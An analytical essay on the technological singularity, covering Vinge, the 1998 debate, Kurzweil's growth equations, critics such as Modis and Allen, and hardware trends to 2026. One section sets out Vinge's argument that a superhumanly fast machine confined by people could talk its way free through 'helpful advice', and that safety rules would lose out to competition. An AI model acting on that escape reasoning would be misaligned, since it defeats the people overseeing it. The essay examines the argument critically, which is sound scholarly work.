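The software developer Hal Finney defended Vinge in an email discussion excerpted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He suggested that simulation might have little effect until it passed some threshold, and that the world's computers still had too little power compared with its brains. Hanson replied that even if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, output might double every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge.

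Hanson's example of the past hundred thousand years shows only that progress can accelerate without faster brains, for instance because the population grows. His point about computers is harder to answer. Finney's threshold would explain the evidence, but then nobody can test the claim until computers reach that threshold.

The comparison with evolution is also limited because simulation saves time only when the simulator already contains the relevant facts. If nobody has measured how the berry's poison acts on a liver, someone has to do the experiment, and a faster computer can't shorten the time the liver takes to respond.

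### A machine that is nobody's tool

Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was drawing on the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would end, but allowed that a more than human intelligence would upset the prediction. On this view, fast progress by people eventually runs into the limits of what people can understand and use, so the acceleration that follows from a singularity can't produce one without superhuman minds.

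Vinge came closest to defining the singularity by independence when he discussed Good. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but ignored its most disturbing consequences. Good had imagined a docile machine that gave advice. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be people's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Rabbits don't choose what people work on and can't make them stop, so the comparison implies that the machine would be independent in both direction and control.

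The comparison is a weak argument, because rabbits had no part in designing people. Vinge gave his reasons in a reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge considered two kinds of confinement.

Vinge argued that a machine that thinks much faster than its human masters could escape physical confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time.

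The other kind consists of rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines.

The argument about the house shows that a fast prisoner would have plenty of time, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters follow the prisoner's advice. The argument about rules depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's ability. If a machine with safety rules were nearly as capable as one without, competitors would have little reason to remove them.

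### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used **weak superhumanity** to mean a mind equivalent to a person's that runs much faster. His example was a prisoner locked in a house who thinks much faster than the captors. **Strong superhumanity** means a better kind of mind. To show the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

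Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed only weak superhumanity. By his definitions, the standard equation for an intelligence explosion could go to infinity without producing strong superhumanity, because it counts researchers and not their intelligence.

Vinge found strong superhumanity hard to describe, but expected such minds to exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow. Parts of one mind could then be copied into another or merged with it, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He argued that our ideas of good and evil might not apply to such minds, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them.

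Vinge thought even the best outcome would be strange. People might become immortal, but a mind that never grew would after a few thousand years be "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", and one that did grow might eventually have little in common with the person it had been. In the worst outcomes, humans might go extinct, though that was perhaps not the most frightening possibility. He also imagined minds of about human ability working as parts of larger ones, some of them only processing signals.

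Vinge had two reasons for thinking the later world would be unpredictable. Its inhabitants would have ideas that nobody today could have, and they might not be separate individuals like those whose behaviour we are used to predicting. Weak superhumanity supports neither reason very well, because it would only make a person think faster.

### Improving people instead of building machines

The third of Vinge's routes, in which people join with computers, is a form of **intelligence amplification**. He thought it was already under way without its developers noticing. Vinge wrote that whenever people get better access to information or to one another, their abilities rise somewhat above the natural level. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good 1993 workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test.

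Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. His proposed projects included tournaments for teams of human and computer chess players, portable access to networks, and direct links between nerves and electronics. He thought even 100 bits a second into the brain would be valuable to a stroke victim.

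Much of this has since happened. Mobile phones provide the portable access, and brain implants have let some paralysed people write and speak through a computer. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and for some years teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same happens in other kinds of work, amplification could be a stage on the way to machines working alone.

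Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he concluded that it might not be. It could create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, which a mind built from scratch might lack.

Intelligence amplification also complicates the idea that progress becomes independent of people. If enhanced people do the inventing, progress is independent only of those who were not enhanced. Vinge allowed for this in 2007, when he defined the singularity as the point at which we "create (or become)" creatures superior to humans.

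### The signs to watch for

Vinge described signs that would precede the singularity and signs that it was not coming, so his forecast is easier to check than Good's. Most of the signs that would precede it are in the 1993 essay, and he added another in 2005.

- **Other creative people run into the novelists' problem.** Comic-book writers had told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Image and video generators have made such effects cheap, although artists now complain more about competition from the machines than about being unable to imagine the future.
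- **Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work, until there is lasting technological unemployment.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, which is a loss for one group and not general unemployment.
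- **Radical ideas become commonplace ever sooner.** Vinge guessed that the delay had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, but by that standard his own idea was slow: it took 33 years to get from his essay to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
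- **Programming comes to resemble biology or teaching.** In 2005 Vinge listed neural networks among the methods for which hardware might at last be powerful enough, and developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour step by step.

The signs against a singularity come from the 1993 essay and the talks of 2005 and 2007.

- **Hardware levels off in the early 2000s because engineers can't automate enough of the design work.** Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept adding computing power by running many processors side by side.
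- **Large software projects fail so badly that demand for better hardware falls.** Many projects have failed, but demand has risen, as the big technology firms' capital spending shows.
- **Programs become more and more bloated, with less and less to show for it.** There is some evidence of this: according to MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.
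- **Software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power.** Nobody can settle this without an agreed measure of how effective software is, although Thorstad's examples from chess and weather prediction fit the pattern.

Most of these signs are weak evidence either way, because a long period of ordinary automation would also replace skilled workers and make special effects cheaper. The hardware prediction is the most useful because Vinge gave both a date and a cause. Engineers did not run into the limit he described. In Finney and colleagues' 1998 email discussion, Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Avoiding that limit removes one way for the forecast to fail, but it does not show that superhuman intelligence is coming.

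### The 1998 debate about unpredictability

In an interview quoted by the writer Kevin Kelly and reproduced by Elon University, Vinge made the strongest form of his claim about the future, explaining that he used the word singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised a debate. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited, including I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology.

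Vinge suggested that we might understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands us. Several critics attacked this comparison. Hanson objected that goldfish can't form abstract ideas, whereas people can form them and explain complicated ones to each other, so a person might understand a much better mind in general outline. Finney (in Finney and colleagues) argued that even an animal's crude model of people can be good enough for its purposes. Butterflies, for example, know nothing of human motives, but they avoid some collectors by staying away from large animals.

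The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that we can make useful predictions without certainty, by judging some outcomes more likely than others. The laws of physics already rule some out. For example, a machine probably can't send a message faster than light, however intelligent it is. Nick Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to influence how it begins.

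Vinge made some concessions when he restated his position in Finney and colleagues. He held that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He deliberately left the speed open, allowing for either a "hard takeoff" or a "soft" one. He later described a hard takeoff as taking days or hours and a soft one as taking years.

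Hanson was satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", but disappointed by what remained of the concept. He wrote "Uncle", conceding that there was no precise theory to debate. To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come were not part of the concept.

That is a fair summary. By 1998 the singularity's best-known advocate had reduced the idea to two claims, neither of which involves a rising growth rate.

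Another participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity was a horizon nobody would ever reach, because as people amplified their own intelligence, they would see further ahead and the horizon would recede. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might see it like that, but he doubted whether "someone" was the right word. An embryo develops continuously into a child, yet few people would say that the embryo had merely moved on to better things. If the change were that large, it would be misleading to describe "us" as having crossed the horizon.

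Sullivan objected instead that no individual can fully understand a Boeing 747, so companies are already superhuman minds of a sort, and in that sense the singularity has happened. He added that even if people dissolved into a soup of shared thoughts, an economist might notice only "a modest increase in GNP". Vinge had heard a similar argument in 1982, when an audience member told him that the slow merging of people and machines into one great organism had happened centuries before.

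The strong claim of unpredictability conflicts with Vinge's essay, which predicts much about the later world, including minds that merge and lasting uses for workers of human ability. The weaker claim is plausible, but earlier changes were also hard to foresee. Vinge's singularity differs from them in its cause, which is that people would no longer be the most capable inventors.

### Competition and Lanier's objection

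Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

The reasoning works well against one country acting alone. It is less convincing if all the governments are afraid, because they would share an interest in stopping, and each would mainly need to know that the others had stopped too. Whether they could find out depends on how easy the work is to hide. A program that runs on an ordinary computer would be almost impossible to police, but today's leading AI systems require very large data centres and chips that few companies can make. The training pauses of 2026 show that developers can stop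 for a time, although a pause by one company does not test what its rivals would do over several years.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, rejects the idea of inevitability. He argues that people build technology and remain responsible for it. In remarks published by NAB Amplify, he said that the better people get at technology, the more responsible they become and "the less we are beholden to fate". He said that the more we imagine we are creating invading aliens, the less responsibility we take for our own work.

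Vinge could accept much of this. He attributed the singularity to "the humans' natural competitiveness" rather than to any will of the machines. He compared people to someone who starts an avalanche, who can choose where to push but cannot stop what follows. The two men disagree about whether competitive people can choose differently. Even if each laboratory is responsible for its own decisions, the laboratories may still fail to agree.

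Lanier's argument about language is a better reply. He told UnHerd that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves, but that how we describe a technology affects our ability to handle it. This applies to a race, where a company that believes its rivals will never stop has a reason to keep going, and by doing so gives them the same reason. Vinge's claim could therefore help bring about the competition it describes. If enough of those involved came to believe that a verified halt was possible, one of his premises would weaken.

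The objection does not hold after a singularity. If machines were designing their successors without human help, technology would in effect be creating itself. Lanier's point about responsibility would then apply to the people who built the first of those machines, and to whether they kept any way to stop the rest.

### If it never happens

Vinge had always claimed that the singularity was inevitable if it was possible, and he took seriously the chance that it wasn't. In September 1998, he ranked the possibilities for the email discussion. He put a very hard takeoff from networks of many small computers first, and no singularity second, because people never learn to manage complex software.

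Vinge developed that second possibility in a February 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He said the singularity was still "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", but that planners should consider alternatives. He argued that events after a singularity would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, so plans for the distant future make practical sense only if the singularity doesn't happen.

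In Vinge's scenario, programmers never find out how to use the hardware they have. Projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and manufacturers stop improving chips that nobody can exploit, even though physics would allow better ones. Research into new materials then slows for lack of better computers, which is the reverse of Solomonoff's loop. Vinge called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering their care homes, asking where the singularity was.

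Vinge's friend Steve Edelson had proposed, half seriously, that the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially, because knowledge piles up faster than human minds can absorb it. Vinge saw some comfort in the possibility that people might catch up if progress slowed.

Vinge then sketched three longer-term futures. In the first, the great powers return to threatening one another with nuclear weapons, and a war ends civilisation in an afternoon. In the second, a golden age much like Stent's, population declines peacefully and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the third much more plausible than the second, and argued that self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth were humanity's best hope of long-term survival.

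## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 2001 to 2024

Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed up progress, whereas Ray Kurzweil sees them as the next product of progress that is already accelerating. Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early speech-recognition software and a reading machine for blind people, holds that the development of life and then of technology has been speeding up for billions of years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gave the theory and its equations, and *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) brought it to a wide public.

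His forecast therefore depends on the trend in a way that Good's does not, and a long slowdown would make Kurzweil's dates wrong.

### Tools that make better tools

Kurzweil began plotting technical trends so that he could design inventions for the world of a few years later. He had noticed that most inventions fail because they come out at the wrong time. He explained the trends by a feedback loop in which each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools that make the next stage faster. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers used computers to design better ones.

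He applies the same idea to biology. DNA kept a record of designs that worked, so later steps took less time. The first steps needed billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000, in his account, a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years.

No single method improves for ever, and Kurzweil agrees that each one, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. As a paradigm nears its limit, money and effort move to a successor, which starts its own S-curve. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep a vacuum inside them. Transistors, which were already selling in portable radios, replaced them. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.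 He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from the twentieth century, and found that this speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's best example outside computing is the Human Genome Project. Biologists in 1990 had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought the rest would take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, the whole genome is read by the end of the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

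The record in computing is impressive, but the law does not explain why a successor must be ready whenever a paradigm reaches its limits. Airliners got faster when jets replaced propellers, but passengers today cross the Atlantic no faster than they did in 1960. Concorde, the faster successor, stopped flying in 2003.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model of computing uses two quantities. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that better knowledge gives proportionately better computers, and that better computers add to knowledge proportionately faster:

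*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so *W* grows exponentially, like the first bank account.

His data showed doubling times getting shorter, so he added a third quantity, *N*, for the money spent on computing. If spending grows exponentially, as *N* = *e*^(*gt*), the second equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*. The solution is:

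*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)]

This is double-exponential growth, so *W* is finite on every date. (The simplified formula that Kurzweil printed raises a power of *t* to another power of *t*. The exponents multiply, so it grows only as the exponential of *t*², which is slower than the growth his own assumptions imply.)

The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines does have the double-exponential form:

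calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 11 months |
| 2050 | 400 million billion billion | 8 months |

Kurzweil wanted a growth curve that did not reach infinity. Ord quotes a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec in which Kurzweil doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

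But the result depends on how Kurzweil treats spending. His equations rule out a finite-time singularity because they make *N* grow independently of progress in computers. Yet he says spending grows because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more effective. That explanation is compatible with the finite-time singularity that Solomonoff found, because if spending rose in proportion to *V*, d*W*/d*t* would be proportional to *W*² and growth would be hyperbolic.

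### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He starts from an estimate that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is:

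10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This sum applies each decade's final rate of progress to the whole decade. Using the rate at the start of each decade instead halves the total to 10,230 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years, and half of that progress falls in the 2090s.

Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years uses the same shortcut, counting each decade at the rate reached only at its end. Ten years at double the 2000 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100. If the rate doubles smoothly every decade, 25 years bring only 67 years of progress, and a full century's worth takes until 2030.

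These corrections are small compared with the claim. They also work in only one direction, because Kurzweil's sum leaves out his belief that the decade needed for each doubling is itself getting shorter.

A more serious difficulty is that there is no agreed way to count "a year of progress", so two people can look at the same decade and disagree about whether the rate doubled. Economists measure innovation by productivity, and Gordon's figures show that American innovation in the decade after 2004 ran at less than half the pace of the decade before.

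### A singularity set by a threshold

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of technical change so fast and far-reaching that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He describes it as the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, where growth rates are still finite but look infinite to an ordinary person. In 2005 he thought the world was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where it turns upwards.

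An exponential curve has no knee, or point where it bends sharply upwards. On a chart of ten doublings, the line appears to turn upwards at about the seventh. On a chart of the same size showing twenty doublings, the seventh lies flat along the bottom and the line appears to turn upwards at about the seventeenth. The position of the apparent knee depends on where the chart stops, so it can't be used to set a date.

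Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on a threshold in computing capacity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which was his estimate of the capacity of all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing at that price, the machines built in one year would have a billion times that capacity. He judged this change profound enough to count as the singularity, which he dated to 2045.

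The other date, 2029, is when Kurzweil expects machines to match people. In the 2005 book he expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince a judge in conversation that it is human. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a stronger prediction he has made since, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. In a shorter test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. Two hours with an expert judge is much harder, but when Kurzweil made the bet, most AI researchers would have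 thought even the short test was decades away.

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, which Kurzweil published in June 2024, keeps both dates but changes some of the assumptions behind them. In 2001 he had put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and called the figure conservatively high. In the new book he takes about 10¹⁴ as the likely maximum, which lowers the hardware target by a factor of 200. He had also expected researchers to find the software of intelligence mainly by copying the brain, but now gives most of the credit to large neural networks trained on data. He used to speak of people multiplying their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but in 2024 he told the *Guardian* a millionfold.

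### People who join the machines

Kurzweil's singularity differs most from Vinge's in what happens to people. He expects them to merge with their technology, using devices the size of blood cells that travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. He writes that technology will then be "indistinguishable from ourselves", and that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. This is intelligence amplification, the third of Vinge's four routes. If it works, people will keep control of the technology because they will be part machine themselves.

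Kurzweil also uses the merger to answer the objection that progress can't keep accelerating because it would become too fast for people to follow. He agrees that people as they are couldn't follow it, but argues that thinking will shift to machines, so human speed will no longer set the limit. In his example, a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, would experience a calendar year as a millennium and use it to make themselves faster still. Kurzweil's theory therefore includes Good's loop, but as the mechanism that keeps an old trend going.

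Kurzweil is less consistent about control. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he expected acceleration to continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". These statements resemble Vinge's view, and they are consistent with the merger Kurzweil predicts only if "our" refers to people who decline to be enhanced. He expects the new intelligences to be these people's devoted servants and to need only a trivial part of their ability to satisfy human wishes. The unenhanced would be well looked after, but they would have no say in the direction of progress and no way to stop it.

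Kurzweil expects the biological share of an enhanced person's mind to shrink quickly, because he treats the biological part as fixed and expects the artificial part to at least double every year. Someone whose thinking was half artificial would be more than 99.9 per cent artificial ten years later. He takes seriously the question of whether that would still be the same person. In the 2001 essay he imagines surgeons replacing his brain bit by bit, with his friends agreeing at every stage that he is still Ray. He then points out that the end result is the same as copying him and destroying the original, which he would regard as his death. He doesn't resolve the puzzle, so "people" may not be the right word for whoever is directing progress in 2045.

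The merger is also the part of the forecast furthest behind schedule. Kurzweil expected the devices for the capillaries by around 2030, and nobody has built anything like them. The implant that Neuralink first put into a patient in January 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, while he estimates that the brain has a hundred trillion connections. If machine intelligence arrives on his schedule but the links between brains and machines don't, the outcome will be closer to Vinge's singularity than to Kurzweil's.

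### The plot of milestones

Kurzweil drew a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, to show that acceleration began long before computers. One axis gives the age of each event, and the other gives the time until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

The two-billion-year gap between the origin of life and complex cells is near one end of the line, and the fourteen-year gap between the personal computer and the web is at the other. Each gap is about half the age of the earlier event, since life is nearly four billion years old and the personal computer was about 28 when the book came out.

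Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart points to the present whenever someone draws it. For example, a chart drawn in 1900 might include the printing press (about 1450), Watt's steam engine (1776), the telegraph (1844) and Edison's lamp (1879). The gaps between them are 326, 68 and 35 years, and each gap is between half and three-quarters of the earlier event's age in 1900. The points would lie near a straight line, and progress would seem to be reaching its climax at the turn of the century.

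The biologist PZ Myers objected on his blog in 2009 that Kurzweil had chosen the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already answered that charge in the 2005 book by combining fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dates differ from list to list, so the plotted points form a thicker line, but the slope is the same.

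The fifteen lists are a good answer to Myers's objection, because they show that Kurzweil did not pick events to suit his theory. They don't answer Kelly's, because all fifteen compilers lived at about the same time and knew more about recent centuries than about remote ages. A historian who gives one line to the Stone Age and one to the personal computer will produce the accelerating pattern without any bias towards a singularity.

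The chart also conflicts with the law it is supposed to support. If the wait after each milestone is half that milestone's age in 2005, the milestones fall 28, 14, 7 and 3.5 years before 2005, and so on, with infinitely many before that date. A straight line of this slope means hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity in 2005, when the chart was drawn. Kurzweil's equations give growth that is finite at every date, and no choice of constants makes that growth hyperbolic.

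### Modis and the missing milestones

Two of the fifteen lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses S-curves to make forecasts. He had also merged overlapping events from thirteen of the lists into 28 "canonical" milestones. Kurzweil reproduced these milestones, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them.

*The Singularity Myth* (2006) argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long. It argues that natural growth follows S-curves and that the history of complexity does too, with the fastest change occurring at about the present. The part of an S-curve that looks like the knee of an exponential comes when the quantity is at about 1 per cent of its ceiling, so it can grow only a hundredfold more.

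Kurzweil replies that paradigms form a cascade, in which each S-curve flattens but the next one takes over. He expects no final ceiling until intelligence has used up the matter and energy within reach, which he puts more than a century away. Past data can't settle whether growth will continue or level off sooner, because the early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth.

Their forecasts do differ. Modis reported in 2021 that the exponential trend predicted about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the transistor, the structure of DNA or the internet, but he could find none. A supporter of Kurzweil would cite gene editing, the smartphone and large language models, which came to public notice in 2022. Kelly's point that people are poor judges of which events in their own time belong on a list that starts with the Big Bang also weakens Modis's argument.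 Modis's count is some evidence against the acceleration, but he and Kurzweil could dispute each candidate.

### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked a different part of the theory in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They thought that even if hardware kept improving, a singularity would also need software as capable as a human mind, which nobody could write without first understanding how the mind works.

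Allen and Greaves argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and exceptions and need more elaborate theories, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that his critics had overestimated the brain's complexity. His main argument dated from 2001. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and by his estimate the part that specifies the brain comes to about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. He argued that the trillions of connections in an adult brain come from repeating a few patterns and from learning, so engineers would need to understand only the patterns.

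A short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on one page, yet people studied the game for more than two thousand years without mastering it. Myers added in 2010 that the genome encodes proteins, not a blueprint for the brain. Those proteins build a brain only by interacting with one another and with a growing body, so biologists would have to understand those interactions too.

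Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience so far. In 2005, Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of every region of the human brain within two decades. In 2024, scientists completed a map of the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. They are still working out what most of the fly's circuits do.

The complexity brake didn't stop AI, because Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that understanding had to come first. Developers of language models trained large networks on enormous quantities of text, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had designed and that researchers still can't fully explain. Kurzweil had half expected this. In 2001 he proposed not only copying the brain but also having computers read "all of the world's literature", which he thought they would be able to do by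 the 2010s. The complexity brake may still apply to anyone who wants to correct a language model.

### More researchers for every doubling

Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who considered Moore's law only "a set of industry expectations and goals". If Isaac is right, chips improve on schedule because companies spend whatever is needed to meet the schedule. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured that spending in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Thorstad uses the eighteenfold rise in research effort they found to argue against Good.

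"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared the growth rate of chip density with the number of researchers behind it. It estimated that number by adding up the relevant research budgets of chip companies and equipment makers and dividing by the wage of a skilled worker. Density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose by nearly 7 per cent a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been.

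Kurzweil's model includes growing budgets, and in his equations the added spending makes progress accelerate, producing a second level of exponential growth. In Bloom and colleagues' data, however, an eighteenfold increase in research only held the growth rate constant when it would otherwise have fallen.

The trend would weaken gradually if the number of researchers stopped growing. If each doubling required 15 per cent more research than the last, a fixed workforce would take 15 per cent longer each time. If the first doubling took two years, the eleventh would take about eight.

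Computer chips are unusually easy to improve. Bloom and colleagues found that each time productivity doubles across the American economy, the next gain of the same proportion takes more than eight times as much research. They also found falling research productivity in crops and medicine. Kurzweil takes his best evidence from computing, so these findings count against extending his law to "all of technology", as he does.

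These findings are consistent with the feedback loop, since better computers do help engineers design better computers. Without that help, the research effort needed for each doubling would presumably have risen faster. But the data show that, up to 2014, each doubling still required more researchers. The trend has continued because companies kept hiring, and it will continue without that hiring only if machines can take over the researchers' work.

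### What $1,000 buys in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began mass production of its newest generation at the end of 2025, three years after the previous one. By the company's figures, the new generation fits about 15 per cent more transistors into the same area, while Moore's law would have required nearly three times as many as before. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but most processors are still flat, and nobody sells nanotube computers. Much of the recent gain in computing power has come from chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once.

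Graphics cards, the ancestors of today's AI chips, allow a rough check of the price trend. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX cost $599 in November 2006, and its GeForce RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999 in January 2025. The table compares what each card offered per inflation-adjusted dollar with the growth Kurzweil's formula gives for the same 18 years.

| What the comparison counts | Growth in calculations per dollar | Doubling time |
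|---|---|---|
| 32-bit calculations on both cards | 143-fold | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit calculations in 2006, 4-bit in 2025 | 4,600-fold | 1.5 years |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 340,000-fold | 1 year |

A 4-bit calculation is much less precise than a 32-bit one, but it is good enough for running many neural networks. (Nvidia's 4-bit figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.) Kurzweil could fairly include it, because he always meant to count every kind of cleverness, and he assumed in 2001 that brain-like calculations would be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. Even with it included, the doubling time is 50% longer than he forecast. In a 2024 TED talk he put the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, or 56 doublings in 85 years. That also averages one doubling every year and a half, with no sign that the yearly doubling he reported in 2001 has sped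 up.

A large shortfall on an exponential curve is at first only a few years' delay. In early 2025, a thousand dollars of 2001 money bought about 3 × 10¹⁵ of the 4-bit calculations per second, a level the formula gives for 2021. That rate is a seventh of Kurzweil's original figure for the brain and about thirty times his new one. Prices then rose because demand from data centres caused a shortage of memory chips in late 2025. Memory prices more than doubled, and in 2026 the same graphics card often sold for well above its list price.

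The delay matters more for Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045, which he based on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the number that $1,000 buys doubled every 1.5 years, it would reach that level in about 2077. For 32-bit calculations alone, the number doubles every 2.5 years and would reach it in about 2125. Kurzweil's assumption about spending has been more accurate, since the big technology firms' investment is approaching the trillion dollars a year he assumed.

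Software could make up the difference. Tadepalli's central estimate was that the computing needed for an AI model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continued for two decades alongside the faster hardware trend, the equivalent of Kurzweil's threshold would arrive in the early 2040s. But estimates of the software trend vary widely, and some of the gains from low-precision arithmetic may appear in both the hardware and software figures.

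## The statements of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045. By October 2026, executives at several large technology companies had said that it was already under way. Most of them said so in a sentence or two, on a podcast or on social media.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Near the singularity, but unclear on which side |
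| 23 February 2025 | Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
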